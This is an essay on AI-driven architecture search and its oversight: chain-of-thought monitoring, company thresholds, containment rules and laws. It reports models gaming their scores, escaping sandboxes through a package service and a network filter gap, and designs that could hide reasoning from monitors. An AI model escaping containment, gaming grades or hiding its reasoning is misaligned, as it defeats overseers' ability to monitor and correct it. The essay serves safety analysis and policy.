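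Others think the companies are exaggerating. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argues that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". He thinks progress may or may not speed up, and sees no particular cause for concern. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". According to the article, Anthropic published its warning days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.

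A commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't make them false, and several of the academics who share the concern have no such motive. Giansiracusa's point about code is sound, because writing code faster speeds up only part of research, but it doesn't address the argument about what would happen if AI took over the other parts too.

If each generation helps to train or grade the next, a model that has learned to game its own grades could pass on that fault, even if *r* is not above 1. Chan and colleagues warn that, without enough oversight, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

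### What architecture search adds to the argument

The history of the transformer is the best argument for taking architecture search seriously as a route to recursive self-improvement. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Anthropic names a replacement for the transformer as the kind of new idea that might be needed to get past a stall. If an automated search found one, the new architecture could improve every later model, including the ones that carry out the search. Genesys and ASI-ARCH have already shown that the routine part of this work can run for more than a thousand designs with little human help.

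Results from these loops so far favour the sceptics. The best designs are about as good as human ones or slightly better, which is far too little to noticeably speed up the next search. ASI-ARCH's benchmark scores at 20 million parameters were almost useless for predicting which of its leading designs would do best at 340 million. If that is typical, small experiments can't replace large ones in architecture research, and fixed compute would limit progress even with unlimited AI researchers.

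Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with architectures than with tasks like making models cheaper to run, because testing an architecture is expensive. They also expect progress to come in spurts, because AI will quickly improve the parts that are easy to check, and further progress will then have to wait for the rest.

Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the measured progress in algorithms came from building larger models, which also supports the sceptics. That part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing. An estimate of *r* that attributes it to research is therefore too high for a future in which software has to improve while the stock of chips stays fixed.

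## What is left for human overseers to check, and what rules require it?

People still have to check the properties of a new architecture that appear only in a large, fully trained model. These include whether safety training works on the model, whether researchers can interpret its internals and whether they can read its reasoning. Genesys and ASI-ARCH measure none of these, and their test models are too small to show them. Company policies and laws on AI safety mostly apply to very large models, so a small architecture search falls outside them. These rules become relevant when a developer uses a discovered design in a frontier model, or when a frontier model runs the search inside the company that made it.

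### Safety training and interpretability

After pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Candidates in Genesys and ASI-ARCH receive only pre-training, and a network with 20 million parameters could not hold a useful conversation anyway. Overseers therefore cannot learn from the candidates' scores whether this later training would work.

Post-training would probably work to some degree on most designs, because it adjusts parameters through gradients, as pre-training does. How long its effects last is less certain. If a developer puts a rule at the start of a long session, a transformer can look it up again at any later token, whereas DeltaNet keeps everything in a fixed-size matrix, where later text can blur the rule. Two designs with the same benchmark average could therefore differ in how reliably they follow the rule 100,000 tokens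 later. Developers can test this by making the same forbidden request after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, but only once they have a model large enough to follow rules.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal values, and some of their tools depend on the architecture. Attention weights, for example, show which earlier tokens fed into a calculation, but a block without attention has none. Other tools analyse the list of numbers that each block passes to the next. These tools should at least run on every Genesys design, because its blocks take in and return arrays of the same shape. But a new block can also keep information in a memory matrix or in *Z*, which a tool built for transformers would not read.

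Interpretability is not yet a dependable way to oversee agents, even on today's models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that making it dependable would take further research breakthroughs. Developers already monitor models' written reasoning routinely, so a new architecture could weaken oversight more by making that reasoning harder to monitor than by making the model harder to interpret.

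### Why a transformer has to write down its reasoning

Before they answer a hard question, current models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. An automatic monitor can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain why the text has to contain part of the real calculation:

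1. For each token, a transformer passes information up through its layers once. A layer can use results from lower layers, for the current token and earlier ones, but never results from higher layers.
2. One pass can therefore hold only a limited number of steps that depend on each other, roughly in proportion to the number of layers.
3. To continue a longer calculation, the model has to write a token. On the next pass, this token enters at the bottom of the network and brings the intermediate result with it.

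If a task needs 1,000 dependent steps and each of a model's 80 layers can do one, the task takes at least 13 passes, so the calculation has to go through the written text at least 12 times. Each token of that text, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, carries less than 16 bits of information, while the list of numbers inside the model might hold 4,096 values of 16 bits each, more than 4,000 times as much.

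People can usually understand the text because the model learned to write from human language. But a model could give words private meanings, or write harmless-looking text while the incriminating part of its reasoning stays unwritten in its layers. For short tasks, it may not need to write anything, so monitoring depends on its tendency to write out its reasoning anyway. Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe risks to involve long planning that the model has to write out, but they call this an open question.

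Monitoring models' reasoning has already been useful. Models that exploit flaws in their scoring have written phrases such as "Let's hack" there, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch cases that a monitor that sees only actions would miss.

### How a new architecture could remove the need to write

A designer can give a model more room for hidden reasoning in at least two ways. The first is to feed the model's final list of numbers back into the bottom of the network in place of a written token. The second is to run the same layers several times for each token. In the example above, running the 80 layers four times would allow 320 steps per pass, so the task would take four passes and the reasoning would go through the text at least three times instead of 12. With the first method, the reasoning might never go through the text.

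Extra steps per token can improve predictions, and nothing in Genesys's or ASI-ARCH's fitness score penalises designs whose reasoning is hidden. Genesys's size rule even favours reusing layers. It accepts only models close to the reference transformer in size, and repeating a calculation with the same parameters can improve a model without making it larger. Its check on computing time rejects a design only if it takes about five times as long as a GPT-style model, so a block that repeats its work three times could pass.

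ASI-ARCH's rules are less favourable to such designs. It stops any run more than twice as slow as DeltaNet and requires code that processes text in parallel chunks. These rules would probably exclude a design that feeds hidden values back through the whole network, because it would have to train one token at a time. But the rules exist to save computing time, and faster code or a looser limit could let such a design through.

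The leading designs from both systems don't appear to have moved in this direction. Many of them build on DeltaNet and Mamba2, which carry a memory from token to token, but each layer has its own memory and never sends results down to a lower layer. The memory's update is also linear, which limits how much reasoning it can do. With a nonlinear update at every token, as in LSTM networks, each new token would add another step to a hidden calculation, regardless of what the token was.

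Engineers can't measure the loss of readable reasoning in a search at this scale, because models this small don't solve problems by writing out long arguments. They could instead calculate from the code how many dependent steps a design can take per token and store that number with its fitness. A large increase would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't show that the trained model does hidden reasoning, since a network with room for 320 steps may never learn to use them.

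### Can developers keep the reasoning readable?

Korbak and colleagues warn about training as well as architecture. Heavy reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning drift away from ordinary language, because this training rewards right answers however the model reaches them. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable text that no longer reflects how it decides.

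Developers need to measure such changes to notice them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, which any capable language model can apply with a prompt. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A design with hidden reasoning would probably lose coverage before legibility, because its text might be clear but leave out the steps that mattered.

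*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring models by reading their reasoning. But it also found that training a model specifically to be monitorable made its behaviour easier to predict from its reasoning, whether or not its monitorability had already declined. It is still unclear how well these gains last through further training or deliberate attempts to evade the monitor.

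That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a new architecture, but training is a weaker safeguard than an architecture in which the model has to write in order to think and would lose ability if it stopped. If a model writes because training rewarded it, a later round of training can remove the habit, and the architecture would not prevent this.

Developers may also want to use monitoring as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that this requires models that keep reasoning in text, or a second model that translates their hidden reasoning into text. It also calls for tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Developers would need to repeat these tests for a new architecture, because the old results apply to a network with a different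 limit on hidden steps.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and explain the decision in the model's published documentation. They do not call for a ban on such architectures, and they suggest studying hybrids that keep part of the reasoning in text. They add that a firm promise to preserve today's form of written reasoning could rule out other methods that make models safer.

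### A hundred designs and a few reviewers

Someone has to decide which designs to put through these tests. Suppose a specialist needs four hours to read one design, compare it with its description and check its results. Reviewing ASI-ARCH's 105 leading designs would take 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks. Reviewing all 1,773 candidates would take about three and a half years. By comparison, the first stage of the search used around 10,000 GPU-hours, which 100 GPUs could finish in just over four days.

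Reading a random sample is a poor way to find rare faults. If five of the 105 designs share a serious fault, a reviewer who reads ten at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to read 47. It makes more sense to read every design that is about to be trained at a much larger size. ASI-ARCH trained five designs at its largest size, and reading all five would take 20 hours. A small random sample of the rest is still useful because it can reveal common faults.

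A family tree of designs reduces the work further. If a Genesys mutation replaces one of five units of similar size, a reviewer who knows the parent has about 36 new lines to read instead of 180. The reviewer still has to consider how the new unit interacts with the old ones, since a leak can pass between two units that each look harmless. If the reviewer finds a fault, the tree also shows which descendants may have inherited it.

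Language models can help with the reading. At Anthropic, an automatic reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site and missed the rest. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems, deciding how much to trust a result and recognising when to give up on an idea.

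Jack Clark, who co-wrote that report, told Axios that organisations still need to work out the tools to verify that what AI systems do is correct and matches human intentions (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*). For an architecture search, the most basic such tool is a good record of what the system tried.

### What a research log can show

In the ten-week experiment by Safdar and Saadeldin, the agent had to write a log entry before every training run. The entry gave the reason for the idea, the published work behind it, the exact change and the computing budget. After the run, the agent added the result and a short interpretation. Accepted changes went into a version history that people can use to rebuild earlier designs, and rejected ideas stayed in the log.

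Writing down the reason for trying an idea before testing it makes it harder to invent one after seeing the result. A complete log records how many ideas failed, so a reader can judge how much the best result might be due to luck. In this case, the researchers also used the log to trace how cautious the agent had become.

A log is less reliable evidence of why an agent did something, because the agent writes it. For instance, Genesys's description of VQH did not match the code. Reviewers therefore also need the code changes and training records, and the agent should not be able to edit either afterward.

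### Where people still stepped in

Safdar and Saadeldin list all nine human interventions in their experiment. People did the following:

- They wrote the original research brief, with the question, the limits and the budget.
- They told the agent to stop checking the job queue itself and wait for a signal when a run finished.
- They gave it access to research papers and allowed it to change code.
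- They moved it to a harder dataset with larger models, and reminded it to retune the training settings.
- They pointed out that it had reached a plateau and asked for structural ideas.
- They required it to read the whole log at the start of each session.
- They demanded bolder ideas, and offered five examples.
- They switched the main test to ImageNet.
- They ended the project after 18 experiments on ImageNet.

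Most of these decisions were about what to look for, when a line of work was exhausted and when to stop. During its long plateau on CIFAR-10, the agent kept proposing similar ideas until people changed the instructions.

The nine interventions also had more influence than their number suggests. After people offered five example directions, the agent's later experiments included versions of all five, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the examples shaped the research. So a claim that an AI system ran a project "autonomously" means little without a list of what people told it. None of the interventions concerned the safety of a design. That is reasonable for a small image classifier, but it leaves open who would raise safety in a project where it mattered.

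### Company thresholds for AI that does AI research

The leading developers have policies on what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these commonly include conditions for halting development. Several policies treat the automation of AI research as a separate danger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High level if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI then has to apply stricter security controls. The Critical level is a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two signs would establish this:

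- a "superhuman research-scientist agent"; or
- a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An internal group of company leaders advises on such decisions, OpenAI's leadership makes them, and a board committee oversees them.

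*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the second sign comes too late. If "several months" means seven, a fivefold pace would already have produced 35 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The essay also objects that nobody has defined a "generation" precisely, and that self-improvement was the only tracked danger with no outside evaluator in the documentation for GPT-5.5. It proposes a halt once models can complete tasks that take people two months, as measured by METR and judged by an independent body.

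The objections about timing and definition are strong, although the superhuman research agent is meant to give an earlier warning. Task length would be easier for outsiders to check than the speed of progress inside a company. But METR has warned that models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure, so the proposed limit would not be clear-cut either.

Anthropic has used a lower multiple. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its higher threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024, and its lower one at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to a report in The Next Web that November. In June the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic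 points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a credible pause needs agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had similar thresholds. A model reached one if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another if it could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a comparable cost.

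These thresholds concern a model's total effect on research and do not mention architecture search, so a system like ASI-ARCH would count only as one contribution to a developer's overall speed. Even a new architecture that cut training compute by 10% would be a one-off gain, far short of a sustained fivefold acceleration.

### OpenAI's containment rules

The risk that has prompted the most action so far comes from research agents rather than the designs they produce. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had used an internal service for distributing software packages as a message board and a route to the internet. An architecture search often gives an agent similar tools, including shared storage, downloadable code and permission to run programs on many GPUs.

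In August, OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI would halt any flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

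In the next failure, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the limit announced in August.

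OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
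| Internal deployment | Staff, in their normal work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the release. It also tests how easy a model is to monitor, during training and before release. These tests would apply to a frontier model with a new architecture and could detect a loss of readable reasoning.

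During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three separate layers of isolation. It has groups of its strongest models try to break out, and it monitors everything that frontier models produce. 日本時事新聞 reports the company's reasons for being so strict at this stage: the models have not finished safety training, research can involve much larger groups of agents than public use does (10,000 in one mathematics project), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

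OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that covers all research jobs in which a model produces output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds, counted only from when a person decides to intervene or an automatic rule triggers the halt. It stops output in the shared computing infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Output also stops if the halt system itself fails. This fixes the slowest part of the September response.

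OpenAI wants to extend the rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes shared limits for all developers. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass the check. These details are critical for new architectures, because a test that only counts suspicious sentences in the written reasoning could pass a model that does most of its reasoning elsewhere.

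### The laws

Four sets of legal rules are most relevant, and all of them apply mainly to developers of the largest models.

| Rules | Who has the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
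| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |

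The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three state laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any state. The EU's code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

Neither Genesys nor ASI-ARCH comes close to these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so ASI-ARCH's largest models, with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens, needed about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations each. California's limit is more than 800,000 times higher than that, and the EU's is about 85,000 times higher. All the training runs in the search together took about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. The EU's AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

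A small laboratory does not become a frontier developer by using a commercial model such as Claude to write its designs. The company that trained that model must meet the developer's duties for it.

The situation is different when a covered company runs the search with its own frontier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU code, and covers risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It applies mainly to models that the company has released, but in some cases it also covers internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. An agent that searches for architectures inside OpenAI could fall under that provision because of what the agent might do, regardless of the designs it finds.

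No law in the table requires anyone to review an architecture itself. A covered developer that adopts a new block has to assess the finished model, so a regulator or auditor may learn about the block only through its effects. The limits also depend on training compute, which better architectures reduce. If algorithms keep becoming 2.1 times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need a tenth as many in about three years, which is below California's limit.

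Stan reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a dangerous system. In September, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a similar mechanism for frontier models. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because a large model can run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control.

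### Is small-scale architecture search ordinary research?

There is a good case that the existing rules are enough. The trained networks are far too weak to cause serious harm, and most of their designs resemble published human ones. A researcher who changed one part of DeltaNet by hand would need no permit, and a language model that makes the same change produces the same network. Extra rules would most burden universities and small companies, which publish their code and results. They would do little to restrain large developers, who have more computing power and often keep their architectures secret.

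The case for more scrutiny rests on the scale of the search and the capability of the agents running it. A search can produce more designs than anyone will read, and a single useful block could end up in many large models. If that block also hid the models' reasoning, developers would lose a safety tool they now rely on, possibly after the design had become standard and expensive to replace. A more capable agent could also do more damage if it escaped its environment. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's goals and promises to find ways to keep people in the loop.

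Each argument is right about a different stage. For a search with small models, normal research practice and a properly isolated agent are enough, and requiring a safety review of every candidate would be wasteful. The strength of the isolation should depend on the agent's abilities, even if the networks it designs are tiny. Before a developer trains one of the designs at frontier scale, people should also read the code, check for leaks, and measure how much reasoning the design can do without writing it out, compared with a standard transformer of similar ability. They should repeat this comparison during training, because a small prototype may not yet have learned to use the hidden steps that its architecture allows.
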